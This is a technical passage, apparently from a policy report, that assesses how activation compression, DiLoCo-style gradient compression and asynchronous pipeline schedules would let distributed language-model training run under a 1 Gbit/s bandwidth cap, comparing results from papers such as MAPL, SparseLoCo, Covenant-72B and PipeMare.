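In their longest test, Aboudib and colleagues trained models on 26 billion tokens. The final perplexity was 21.75 without compression, 21.60 at 100-fold compression and 21.77 at 128-fold. However, the uncompressed model used AdamW, the common version of Adam, while the compressed models used Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the strength of each matrix update across its directions. In their own tests, Muon also made uncompressed models learn faster, so the comparison understates how much compression worsens perplexity.

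A shorter test included a comparison with the same optimizer. After 12 hours on eight A10Gs, the uncompressed model trained with AdamW on a 10 Gbit/s network had a loss of 3.86. With AdamW and 128-fold compression over 80 Mbit/s links, the loss was 4.05, about 5 percent higher, even though this run had processed 4 percent more tokens. Switching the compressed model to Muon lowered the loss to 3.98. The gap might have shrunk with more training, because these runs covered only about 300 million tokens, and in the long runs the compressed models started more slowly and caught up later.

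The 80 Mbit/s links slowed uncompressed training from 7,530 tokens per second to 609, while ResBM reached 7,837 with AdamW and 6,795 with Muon. Muon was slower because it needs more computation per step.

Macrocosmos has also tried ResBM on a much larger model, with 100 billion parameters and 64-fold compression (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). Each of the model's 16 stages ran on a single A100 GPU, and the GPUs were spread over five US data centres, with a median upload speed of 856 Mbit/s. During training phases, the system averaged about 65 percent of the speed of GPUs in one place. Synchronising the three replicas took 18 percent of the total time. The run ended after 1.1 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent of what the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would require, and Cruz doesn't compare its loss with that of an uncompressed model, so the run provides evidence about speed but little about how well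 such a model would learn.

### Learning the projection

*Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) reports the most direct evidence against Subspace Networks. Its models had 150 million, 500 million or 1 billion parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The uncompressed models and one of the paper's two versions of Subspace Networks used Muon. All the compressed models sent 256 coordinates per token, so the compression ratio rose with model width. The table gives the final loss with four pipeline stages.

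| Model size | Compression | No compression | Subspace Networks with Muon | Learned projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 4-fold | 3.13 | 3.39 | 3.16 |
| 500 million | 6-fold | 2.84 | 3.09 | 2.79 |
| 1 billion | 8-fold | 2.68 | 3.05 | 2.72 |

Subspace Networks had a loss 8 to 14 percent higher than the uncompressed model's, and up to 15 percent higher with eight stages. These gaps are large for such mild compression, since Ramasinghe and colleagues found none at 100-fold. Janson and colleagues also tested Subspace Networks with AdamW, and the 1-billion-parameter model was 26 percent worse, but that figure is less useful because the uncompressed model still used Muon.

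MAPL gives each boundary its own projection matrix U and trains it along with the model. After every update, MAPL makes the columns of U orthonormal again (length 1 and at right angles), because a projection trained without this correction did worse than a fixed random one. MAPL doesn't constrain the model's weights to keep activations in the subspace, so the projection loses some information, though less as training continues. When MAPL sent 128 of 1,024 dimensions, a learned projection kept about 80 percent of the activations' squared length, measured after subtracting the embeddings, while a fixed one kept 36 percent.

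MAPL also replaces the fixed parts of the embeddings with a small trainable table at each stage. The table supplies an approximate starting vector for every token, and only the difference from that vector crosses the boundary between stages.

Subspace Networks seems to do poorly mostly because it constrains the weights so that every layer writes into the same small subspace. Janson and colleagues blame the subspace being fixed, but learning it helped little in their own tests. In the 150-million-parameter model with four stages, a fixed random projection with unconstrained weights and the new embedding tables gave a loss of 3.167. Learning the projection lowered this only to 3.156, while Subspace Networks reached 3.39. The embeddings matter somewhat more. With eight stages, switching MAPL back to fixed embeddings raised its loss from 3.165 to 3.212, still well below the 3.40 of Subspace Networks.

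One check by Janson and colleagues casts doubt on their reproduction. If the weights stay in the subspace, projecting the activations changes nothing, so removing the projection from the finished model should do no harm. When they removed it, the loss rose by 3.4 to 8.3, and some models became worse than random guessing. The activations in their version had evidently left the subspace, so the compression lost information, whereas the original paper describes it as lossless. Their code may have enforced the constraint incompletely. The original method may also have this problem, because the subspace changes every 500 steps, and weights learned in the old subspace would lie partly outside the new one unless the method projected them again.

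The choice of optimizer may explain another part of the disagreement. Ramasinghe and colleagues compared their method with models trained by AdamW, which tends to concentrate a model's output matrices in a few directions, so restricting them to a few directions does little harm. Aboudib and colleagues found that Muon spreads the matrices over more directions, which makes the activations harder to compress. In an uncompressed model trained with Muon, Janson and colleagues needed about 250 of 1,024 dimensions to keep 99 percent of the activations' squared length, which is about 4-fold compression. Training a model with the compression in place can reduce that number, but 100-fold compression would require reducing it to about 10.

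In MAPL's own experiments, models trained with up to 8-fold compression performed nearly as well as uncompressed ones. At 1 billion parameters, the loss was 1.4 percent above the uncompressed model's with four stages and 2.0 percent above it with eight. The average score on four question-answering tests was 43.3 percent with four stages, compared with 44.1 percent without compression. The 500-million-parameter model had a lower loss with compression than without it, so differences of 1 or 2 percent between single runs may be partly chance.

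Janson and colleagues reached 16-fold compression by replacing the coordinates with entries from a shared codebook, a form of quantization that used 8 bits per coordinate. The loss rose only to 2.76, but the average test score fell to 32.4 percent, close to the roughly 31 percent expected from guessing. Either the codebook did damage that isn't reflected in the loss, or something went wrong in the testing. The 16-fold result is weak evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

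### Larger runs by Pluralis

Pluralis has continued to use Subspace Networks in larger models. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a public run with 7.5 billion parameters and 100-fold compression, and says that an outside group has replicated the method at 1 billion parameters. (Snewin's worked example both starts from and sends 32-bit numbers. Against 16-bit activations, the compression would be 50-fold.) These results are the closest thing to a reply to the critics, though they do not address the critics' measurements.

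Agora, the volunteer run that nearly matched the loss of a centralised reference run, is stronger evidence. It used Subspace Networks for its 100-fold compression between stages, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. The model was trained on more than 60 tokens per parameter, and on about 20 times as many tokens in total as in ResBM's longest test. Its final loss is hard to reconcile with a penalty of 14 percent or more. But the comparison was between two whole training systems, so it did not isolate the effect of the compression. If the reference model had the same constraint on its weights, the similar losses would not show how much the constraint raises the loss. A 13-billion-parameter run followed in September 2026, but it was a systems test that stopped at 62 billion tokens.

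### What the dispute means for a 1 Gbit/s cap

In the running example, each boundary needs 11 Gbit/s in each direction, so 11-fold compression would allow full speed under a cap of 1 Gbit/s on each link. The harm that compression does to training matters as much as the ratio. The table gives rough estimates of the recovery in each case, based on the scaling law used earlier to convert losses into computation. It uses Janson and colleagues' results for models with 1 billion parameters, with ranges covering four and eight stages, and leaves out the short waits at the start and end of each step.

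| Method | Compression | Speed | Computation needed for the same loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| Subspace Networks, as Ramasinghe and colleagues report | 100 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Subspace Networks, as Janson and colleagues report | 8 | 72% | 15–19 times as much | 4–5% |
| MAPL | 8 | 72% | 1.3–1.5 times as much | 47–54% |
| MAPL with a codebook | 16 | 100% | 1.6–1.9 times as much | 54–62% |

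Janson and colleagues' measurements of Subspace Networks imply that a trainer would do better to send uncompressed activations and wait, while Ramasinghe and colleagues' results imply that the cap barely affects the pipeline. The law is unreliable for a gap as large as 14 percent, but any reasonable conversion would leave the two results far apart. MAPL's result falls between them and comes from the fairest comparison, because its baseline used the same optimizer and number of tokens. MAPL recovers noticeably more than the 31 to 35 percent estimated for 4-bit rounding, though this was shown only in models far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

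It is also unclear how many coordinates a much larger model needs. If 256 were enough at Llama's width of 16,384, the compression would be 64-fold, but if the number has to grow in proportion to the width, the compression ratio would stay the same. MAPL's tests cover only widths from 1,024 to 2,048. Orion-100B used 64-fold compression in a large model but did not train it long enough to answer the question.

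A cap on each group's total traffic would halve the speed of the 8-fold methods. At 100-fold compression, a middle stage's two streams together need 0.22 Gbit/s, so the pipeline would still run at full speed and could support chips more than four times as fast. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's upper threshold of 10 Mbit/s, the same pipeline would run at about 5 percent of its uncapped speed, even if the compression did not reduce quality. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine activation compression with SparseLoCo, a method that reduces the traffic between replicas.

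## Reducing gradient traffic between copies of a stage

The trainer in the running example uses 16 replicas to finish in months rather than years. Each stage therefore has 16 copies in different groups, and these copies must combine their weight gradients. Groups that hold different stages share no weights, so the run has four separate gradient exchanges, each among 16 groups.

With 16-bit numbers and an exchange at every step, each group sends about 130 Gbit/s on average. A trainer can reduce this traffic by making the exchanges smaller, less frequent, or both.

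### Fewer bits and fewer values

Weight gradients tolerate rounding better than activations do. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* describes runs that sent weight changes as 4-bit numbers, each with a sign and a three-bit exponent, so they could represent only powers of two. The receiving replicas added them up as 32-bit numbers to avoid further rounding. This did no measurable harm in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

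*Top-k sparsification* gets below one bit per weight by sending only the k values farthest from zero, along with their positions. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) describes SparseLoCo, which divides each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and chooses the values farthest from zero in each block. A block has 4,096 positions, so each position takes 12 bits to identify. If the sender picks 64 values and rounds each to 2 bits, a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 65,536, a compression ratio of 73. Most of those bits encode positions, which a more efficient code can shrink by a quarter or more.

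Sparse messages are harder to add up, however. Each replica picks different positions, so a partial sum passed around a ring would gain more nonzero values at each step. Replicas therefore usually send their messages to every other replica, and the traffic each one receives grows with the number of replicas. In the running example, each group's message would be 2.8 GB, and each group would receive 15 of them, or 41 GB. A ring exchange with 4-bit numbers takes 95 GB in each direction, only 2.3 times as much, and the advantage of sparse messages would disappear at about 37 replicas.

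### Error feedback

Dropping gradient values harms training. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* found that dropping values was significantly worse than lowering their precision. One reason is that a weight's gradient may be steady but too small to ever be among the k largest that are sent, so the weight never changes.

*Error feedback* fixes this. The sender keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes before choosing what to send. Suppose a replica computes changes of 5, 3 and 2 for three weights in every round and can send only one value per round.

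| Round | Leftovers plus new changes | Sent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 5 for the first weight | 0, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 4 | 6 for the second | 5, 0, 4 |
| 3 | 10, 3, 6 | 10 for the first | 0, 3, 6 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 8 | 8 for the third | 5, 6, 0 |

Without error feedback, the replica would send 5 for the first weight four times and nothing for the other two. Instead, it has sent 15, 6 and 8 of the intended 20, 12 and 8, and will send the rest later. Error feedback corrects rounding errors in the same way. It requires storing one number per weight and adds some delay, since part of each message comes from gradients computed several rounds earlier. SparseLoCo multiplies the leftovers by 0.95 each round so that older ones have less effect.

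### DiLoCo

DiLoCo makes the exchanges rarer. It works in rounds:

1. All replicas start from the same weights θ.
2. Each replica r makes H ordinary updates with AdamW on its own data, without communicating, and ends up with weights θᵣ.
3. It computes the difference Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, called the *pseudo-gradient*.
4. The replicas average these differences to get Δ.
5. Every replica applies the same outer update to the old weights, m ← βm + Δ and then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm), and starts the next round from the result.

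The pseudo-gradient points from a replica's final weights back to its starting weights, so subtracting it moves the weights toward the final ones, as with an ordinary gradient. If α is 1 and β is 0, the new weights are the average of the replicas' weights. In practice β is about 0.9, and the momentum m carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the next update.

Each of these operations treats every weight separately, so a group can carry them out for its own stage without access to the rest of the model. Each group needs extra memory for the old weights and the momentum, which at 4 bytes each per parameter comes to 0.8 terabytes per group in the running example. The group can keep both in its slower memory because it needs them only once per round.

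*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a 150-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 500 local steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a run that exchanged gradients at every step and used the same amount of data and computation. That run was at a disadvantage because its batch was eight times the normal size. A run with normal batches and eight times as many sequential updates reached 14.72.

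### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, replicas stop training while they exchange their changes. With 100 local steps and 4-bit numbers, each group in the running example sends 95 GB after every 40 minutes of computing. This takes almost 13 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s link, even if activations use none of it. Training therefore slows considerably, although the average rate is only 0.32 Gbit/s.

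Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the model into fragments of about three layers and synchronises them in turn. Each fragment still gets H local steps between exchanges, but the exchanges are staggered, which spreads the traffic over the whole round. Training continues while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged change arrives a few steps later, the replica applies the outer update to the fragment's old weights and averages the result with its current weights.

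In the running example, three of a stage's 32 layers amount to about 9 GB, which takes 71 seconds, or three training steps, to send at 1 Gbit/s. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* recommends an overlap of at most five steps and found that ten raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent, so this exchange could run entirely in the background.

The paper compares Streaming DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on a model with 1 billion parameters and two replicas. After 250 billion tokens, both had a loss of 2.45, but Streaming DiLoCo had sent 11 terabytes and data parallelism had sent 4,418 terabytes. The shortest run, on 25 billion tokens, would take 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth. At 1 Gbit/s, it would take 0.88 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 109 hours with data parallelism.

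Synchronising in fragments seems to matter for stability as well as bandwidth. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the five-step overlap but without fragments. Training diverged after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings that the Streaming DiLoCo paper recommends. A newer variant, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), aims to keep a run going when hardware fails.

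### SparseLoCo and Covenant-72B

Top-k sparsification works badly with DiLoCo's outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the momentum keeps repeating the few large values sent until they dominate the updates. SparseLoCo therefore drops the outer momentum and relies on error feedback, which also carries earlier changes forward.

In tests on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 15 local steps, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76, or 2.87 without its momentum. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 while sending 128 of every 4,096 values at 2 bits each, almost matching the 2.69 of ordinary data parallelism. Choosing the values at random instead gave 2.98, and rounding them to 1 bit gave 4.79. With 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and 50 local steps, SparseLoCo reached 2.36 and data parallelism 2.34. According to the scaling law used earlier, closing that gap would take roughly 20 percent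 more computation.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. Up to 20 replicas contributed to each round, each taking 30 local steps between exchanges. Each replica sent 64 of every 4,096 values, at 2 bits per value. The paper reports more than 146-fold compression relative to 32-bit numbers, which is equivalent to more than 73-fold relative to 16-bit numbers.

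Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run of a 10-billion-parameter model using DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers, the figure was 82 percent.

Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, which do not fit these times. At the stated compression, one replica's message is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload, and the messages from the other 19 replicas take ten minutes to download. The 70 seconds would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes per second, or if they applied to each of a replica's eight chips. Either way, a replica would have had about 4 Gbit/s for downloads. With 500 Mbit/s for the whole replica, the chips would have been computing only 60 to 70 percent of the time.

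The finished model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2, but 80.6 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against 84.3. The data probably explains much of the MMLU result. Sarfi and colleagues list a score of 61.1 at 1 trillion tokens, and the run ended with 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics. Nobody trained the same model on the same data in a single data centre, so how much SparseLoCo reduces quality at this size is unknown. A score close to Llama 2's on about half as many tokens suggests that the loss was not severe.

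Every replica in the Covenant-72B run fit on one machine, so the run provides good evidence about traffic between replicas but none about models that have to be split between groups.

### DiLoCoX

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) splits each replica into pipeline stages. Each group of chips holds one stage, runs its own local steps and outer update, and exchanges changes only with other copies of the same stage. The paper used this method to train a 107-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 on 20 machines with eight Nvidia A800 chips each.

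The paper reports a 1,000-fold reduction in traffic, which comes from taking 125 local steps between exchanges and compressing the resulting weight changes in two ways (125 × 2 × 4). The first replaces each matrix of changes with the product of two thinner ones, which halves the data. The second rounds the results to 4 bits, which cuts the data by another factor of four. The replicas also exchange each round's changes during the next round and apply them one round late, so they do not have to wait for the exchange to finish.

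| Configuration at 1 Gbit/s | Loss after 4,000 steps | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 3.90 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |
| DiLoCoX without the delay | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |

The full system was 357 times faster than ordinary data parallelism. Its loss was almost 8 percent higher, though Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible. Under the scaling law, making up that difference would take nearly five times as much computation, but the law is a poor guide so early in training. Compression caused most of the increase in loss. The delay added only 0.05 to the loss and made training 70 percent faster.

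The factor of 357 is also a poor measure of how much of the speed lost to the bandwidth cap was recovered, because the baseline was extremely slow. Even at the improved speed of 3,728 tokens per second, the chips ran at about 5 percent of their peak operations per second, compared with about 40 percent in Meta's Llama 3.1 run. Qi and colleagues don't report a speed without the cap, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from the network.

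They also applied the 1 Gbit/s limit only to traffic between replicas. At 16 bytes per parameter, a replica needs 1.7 terabytes of memory, which takes at least six of their machines, so activations must have crossed between machines over faster connections. The proposed caps would apply the same limit to that traffic.

### Compressing activations as well

Obeidi and colleagues compressed both kinds of traffic, using SparseLoCo between replicas and a simplified form of Subspace Networks between stages. Their models had between 178 million and 1 billion parameters, and most tests used eight replicas of four stages each, with 50 local steps. They left out the Subspace Networks step that forces the weights back into the subspace, because it raised the loss from 2.84 to 2.88. This supports Janson and colleagues' finding that projection works better when the weights aren't confined to the subspace.

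The table shows the increase in loss for the 512-million-parameter model, relative to SparseLoCo with uncompressed activations.

| Activation compression | All replicas compressed | Half of them compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 24-fold | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 96-fold | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 768-fold | 12.4% | 9.8% |

In the largest model, 8-fold compression of all replicas increased the loss by 5.9 percent. These results make 100-fold compression without any loss of quality look less likely, although better settings can reduce the damage. Tuning the learning rates lowered the 512-million-parameter model's loss under 8-fold compression from 2.84 to 2.82, compared with 2.73 without compression. When Obeidi and colleagues also trained on 20 percent more tokens, the loss fell to 2.78, or to 2.75 with half of the replicas compressed. The scaling law would have predicted that closing most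 of the gap required many more extra tokens, so it may overstate how much compression harms small models like these.

The idea behind the mixed runs is that some participants own a whole data centre and can run a replica without sending activations over slow links. Only the replicas that depend on slow links compress their activations. Obeidi and colleagues explain the advantage as follows. Projection discards part of every activation gradient, which pushes the weight changes of all compressed replicas off course in the same way. Averaging removes random errors but not a shared one. Let Δ be the correct change and B the shared error. Compressed replicas then contribute Δ − B on average, and uncompressed ones contribute Δ. If a fraction α of the replicas is uncompressed, the overall average is

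Δ − (1 − α)B.

Leaving half of the replicas uncompressed halves the error. Stronger compression increases B, which fits the growing advantage in the table.

This explanation is incomplete. The formula does not depend on local steps, but when the replicas exchanged gradients at every step, mixing raised the loss slightly (2.83, compared with 2.81 when all replicas compressed). Obeidi and colleagues argue that the error builds up during local steps, which makes the correction more valuable. That could explain why mixing helps less without local steps, but not why it raises the loss. A difference of 0.02 between single runs may also be due to chance. The loss is also an average over all replicas, so in the mixed runs half of it comes from replicas that lose no information at their boundaries.

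A trainer under a treaty could rarely use this method. If every group has the same cap and the model is too large for one group, every replica depends on slow links. The method would help only if some of the trainer's clusters were exempt from the cap or had much larger groups.

### Drift between replicas

During local steps, each replica trains on its own data and computes gradients at its own weights, which drift away from those of the other replicas. The further the replicas drift apart, the less their average update resembles the one they would have made by synchronizing at every step. More local steps increase this drift, and averaging over more replicas worsens its effects.

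Sarfi and colleagues measured both effects on their 512-million-parameter model. Ordinary data parallelism reached a loss of 2.69. The table gives SparseLoCo's best result among the tested fractions of values sent.

| Local steps | Method | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | DiLoCo | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| 15 | SparseLoCo | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
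| 50 | SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | DiLoCo | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |
| 100 | SparseLoCo | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

Sparsification saves less when replicas take more local steps between exchanges. With eight replicas and 15 local steps, SparseLoCo did best when it sent about 3 percent of the values. With 100 local steps, it had to send 25 percent. Both settings send about the same number of values per training step, but the smaller, more frequent exchanges gave a lower loss (2.70 versus 2.82).

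Drift is also an argument against using as few pipeline stages as possible. With two stages instead of four, the same chips form 32 replicas instead of 16. In the table, that change raises SparseLoCo's loss by about 1 percent with 15 local steps and 5 percent with 100.

DiLoCo's loss penalty relative to data parallelism is generally smaller for larger models. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, eight DiLoCo replicas with 30 local steps had a loss 3.9 percent above that of data parallelism at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 percent above it at 2.4 billion. The paper's fitted laws predict that DiLoCo overtakes data parallelism as models grow, even with many replicas. With four replicas, however, the gap stopped shrinking and was about 0.3 percent at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, whereas the laws predict that DiLoCo's loss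 would be about 0.35 percent lower than data parallelism's at 10 billion. This discrepancy may be partly because the two larger models used predicted settings rather than tuned ones, but it still makes extrapolation to hundreds of billions of parameters risky.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same data to estimate that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Naively extending the trend implies that 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computation as one. A treaty violator would need far fewer replicas. Lucid Computing's reference run has about 440 racks, or about 63 replicas if each takes seven racks. The same trend implies that 63 replicas would need 2.2 times as much computation as one, although the data only go up to eight replicas.

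### Why activation traffic remains

None of these methods reduces the traffic inside a replica. A replica can train for 100 steps without the others' weight changes because it has a complete model, but a pipeline stage can't start on a microbatch until the previous stage's activations arrive. Averaging activations over time doesn't help, because the next stage needs each token's own activation vector. For the same reason, error feedback can't correct a compressed activation later, unless the same text is used again in training, as in AQ-SGD.

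If a cap of 1 Gbit/s applies to each group's total traffic, the four-stage pipeline with 16-bit activations runs at about 4.5 percent of its uncapped speed, no matter how rarely the replicas synchronise. At that speed, 100 local steps take almost 15 hours, and sending the 4-bit weight changes uses less than 2 percent of the link's capacity.

If the trainer can also compress activations 100-fold, the activations and weight changes together fit under the cap at full speed, and the weight changes again become the larger of the two flows.

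## Schedules that do not wait for slow links

Compression and local steps reduce the data that a run sends. A better schedule sends the same amount but keeps the chips busy while the data travels. With *overlapping*, a group computes on one microbatch while it sends the results of another, which leaves the weight updates unchanged. With *asynchronous* updates, a group also starts new microbatches before its weights include the updates from earlier ones. This removes more waiting, but the gradients are slightly out of date.

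### What overlapping can gain

Let C be the time a stage needs to compute on one microbatch, and let M now stand for the time its link needs to send the results. A stage that finishes sending before it computes again takes C + M per microbatch. A stage that does both at once takes only the longer of the two, max(C, M). Overlapping therefore speeds up the run by a factor of

(C + M) / max(C, M).

This factor is 2 when C and M are equal and smaller in every other case.

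In the running example, C is 0.75 seconds. A microbatch's 1 GB of activations takes 8.2 seconds to cross a 1 Gbit/s link, so M is about 11 times C. Overlapping cuts the time per microbatch from 8.9 to 8.2 seconds, a gain of 9 percent. The gain rises to 36 percent with 4-bit numbers and to the full factor of two with 11-fold compression. At 100-fold compression it falls back to 11 percent, because sending takes so little time that overlapping it saves little.

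The speeds given earlier for the running example already assume full overlap, so a trainer cannot add these gains to them. *PipeDream* (Harlap, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) already described a system that sent activations and gradients in the background. Its planner estimated a pipeline's speed from the slowest stage or transfer rather than adding the two together.

### What asynchronous updates can gain

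Even with full overlap, a synchronous pipeline still waits for the transfers at the start and end of each batch. Over a 1 Gbit/s link, a step with 32 microbatches takes 5.1 minutes. An asynchronous pipeline takes 4.4 minutes because it stays full, making it 17 percent faster.

The step cannot take less than 4.4 minutes, because the link needs that long to carry the data. The trainer could also get about half of the improvement without asynchronous updates by splitting the batch into 64 smaller microbatches, which shortens the synchronous step to 4.7 minutes.

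Asynchronous updates help most in long pipelines. For example, the 41-stage pipeline on groups of two H100s would be idle 49 percent of the time with synchronous updates and 41 microbatches per batch. Asynchronous updates would keep the pipeline full and nearly double its speed, if the links could keep up. That weakens one reason why a cap on very small groups would be more effective than a cap on large ones, but each boundary would still need 3.5 Gbit/s when the groups' memory is full.

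### An asynchronous pipeline, tick by tick

Suppose a pipeline has four stages, each forward or backward pass takes one clock tick, and transfers take no time. Each stage updates its weights as soon as it finishes the backward pass for a microbatch. The table shows the pipeline once it is full. F5 is the forward pass for microbatch 5, and B5 is its backward pass followed by the update.

| Tick | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
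|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | **F5** | B2 | F6 | B3 | F7 | B4 | F8 | **B5** |
| Stage 2 | B2 | **F5** | B3 | F6 | B4 | F7 | **B5** | F8 |
| Stage 3 | F4 | B3 | **F5** | B4 | F6 | **B5** | F7 | B6 |
| Stage 4 | B3 | F4 | B4 | **F5** | **B5** | F6 | B6 | F7 |

No stage is ever idle. But when stage 1 runs the forward pass for microbatch 5 at tick 9, its weights include only the update from microbatch 1. By tick 16, when the gradient comes back, the stage has also applied the updates from microbatches 2, 3 and 4. The gradient was computed for weights that the stage has since changed three times, so its *staleness* is 3.

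Stage 2 makes two updates between its forward and backward passes for microbatch 5, and stage 3 makes one. Stage 4 runs the backward pass immediately after the forward pass, so its gradient is fresh. In general, the gradient at stage i of S is S − i updates old. The early stages have the stalest gradients because their microbatches have the longest round trip.

Slow links lengthen each microbatch's trip through the pipeline and back. If each transfer takes as long as a stage's forward and backward passes combined, the pipeline needs ten microbatches in progress to stay busy, and the first stage's gradients are nine updates old.

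### Storing old weights

The schedule must also specify which weights stage 1 uses in the backward pass. If stage 1 uses its current weights, the forward and backward passes for microbatch 5 use different versions of the model, and the result is not a true gradient of either. Harlap and colleagues found that this can prevent a model from converging. Their solution, *weight stashing*, stores the weights used in each forward pass until the matching backward pass. The gradient is then correct for the old weights, although the stage still applies it to the new ones.

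The first stage may need as many versions of its weights as there are microbatches in progress. In the running example, one version takes 0.2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so three extra copies take 0.6 terabytes. With ten microbatches in progress, nine extra copies take 1.8 terabytes and the intermediate results take another 3.2, which exceeds the group's 3.5 free terabytes unless the group recomputes activations. In the 41-stage pipeline, 40 extra copies would need five times a group's entire fast memory. A group can move old copies to its slower memory, but must fetch them back in time for each backward pass.

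A successor, PipeDream-2BW, needs only two versions. Narayanan, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-Efficient Pipeline-Parallel DNN Training*, add up the gradients of a whole batch before each update. When a stage creates new weights, the microbatches already in progress finish with the old version. All microbatches in the third batch, for example, use weights that include the update from the first batch but not the second. The rule for simple gradient descent becomes

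w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t−1)),

where g(w(t−1)) is the gradient at the previous version of the weights. Every stage has a staleness of exactly 1, no matter how long the pipeline is. This works as long as a batch contains at least as many microbatches as the pipeline has in progress. The running example has 32 per batch and needs at most ten in progress, so it qualifies, and the extra copy takes only 0.2 terabytes per group.

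The system was up to 3.2 times faster than GPipe. Much of that advantage came from memory limits that kept GPipe from using many microbatches. In the running example without a cap, a synchronous pipeline is idle 8.6 percent of the time, so eliminating the idle time makes training only 9 percent faster.

### Why stale gradients cause instability

*PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains the danger of old gradients with a model that has a single weight w and a loss of λw²/2, where λ measures how steeply the loss curves. The gradient is λw, and the loss is lowest at w = 0. Suppose the step size η is 1/λ and w starts at 1. With fresh gradients, w reaches 0 in one step. With gradients that are one step old, w repeats the cycle 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 forever, because each time it reaches 0, the old gradient pushes it past.

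They prove that training with a staleness of τ remains stable only if the step size is at most

(2/λ) · sin(π / (4τ + 2)).

The limit is 2/λ without staleness, half that at a staleness of 1, and about a thirteenth of 2/λ at a staleness of 10. For large staleness τ, it shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.

PipeMare therefore starts training with smaller steps in the early pipeline stages, dividing the learning rate by the staleness, and gradually returns to the normal rate. It estimates old weights from their recent speed and direction of change instead of storing them, which corrects part of the mismatch between the forward and backward passes. On an image classifier and a translation model, it nearly matched the quality of synchronous training while using up to 2.7 times less memory or keeping the pipeline up to 4.3 times busier. In later tests on language models, it did much worse.

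### Momentum as a correction

Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization*, tried to predict where the weights would be when a gradient arrived. Nesterov's method, an optimization technique from 1983, extends the last update by a fraction γ and computes the gradient at that point. Their version then makes the update

w(t+1) = w(t) + d − η(1 − γ)g, with d = γ(w(t) − w(t−1)),

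where g is the late gradient. If γ is close to 1, each new gradient changes the direction of movement only slightly, and the weights follow a nearly straight path. Looking ahead along this path brings the point at which the gradient is computed closer to the weights that will receive it.

In practice, the method is NAdam, a version of Adam with Nesterov momentum, with the momentum setting raised from the usual 0.9 to 0.99. Ajanthan and colleagues tested it on a language model with 134 million parameters and eight stages. It reached a lower loss than synchronous training, while PipeDream and PipeMare did far worse. However, the synchronous run used AdamW with its usual settings, so the result does not show that stale gradients are harmless. A fair test would have used the same optimizer in both runs.

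With 1 billion parameters and eight stages, the asynchronous method again reached a lower loss than GPipe. In longer pipelines its loss was slightly higher than GPipe's, but it trained much faster. Going from 4 stages to 24, with a deeper model to match, made training 2.5 times slower with the asynchronous method and 8.5 times slower with GPipe. GPipe had only four microbatches per batch in these tests, so by the usual formula its 24 stages would be idle 85 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent if it had 32 microbatches.

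The method also worked in SWARM, where a version that stored no old weights learned faster than SWARM's own synchronous training, while plain asynchronous updates were unstable.

### Choosing an optimizer that tolerates staleness

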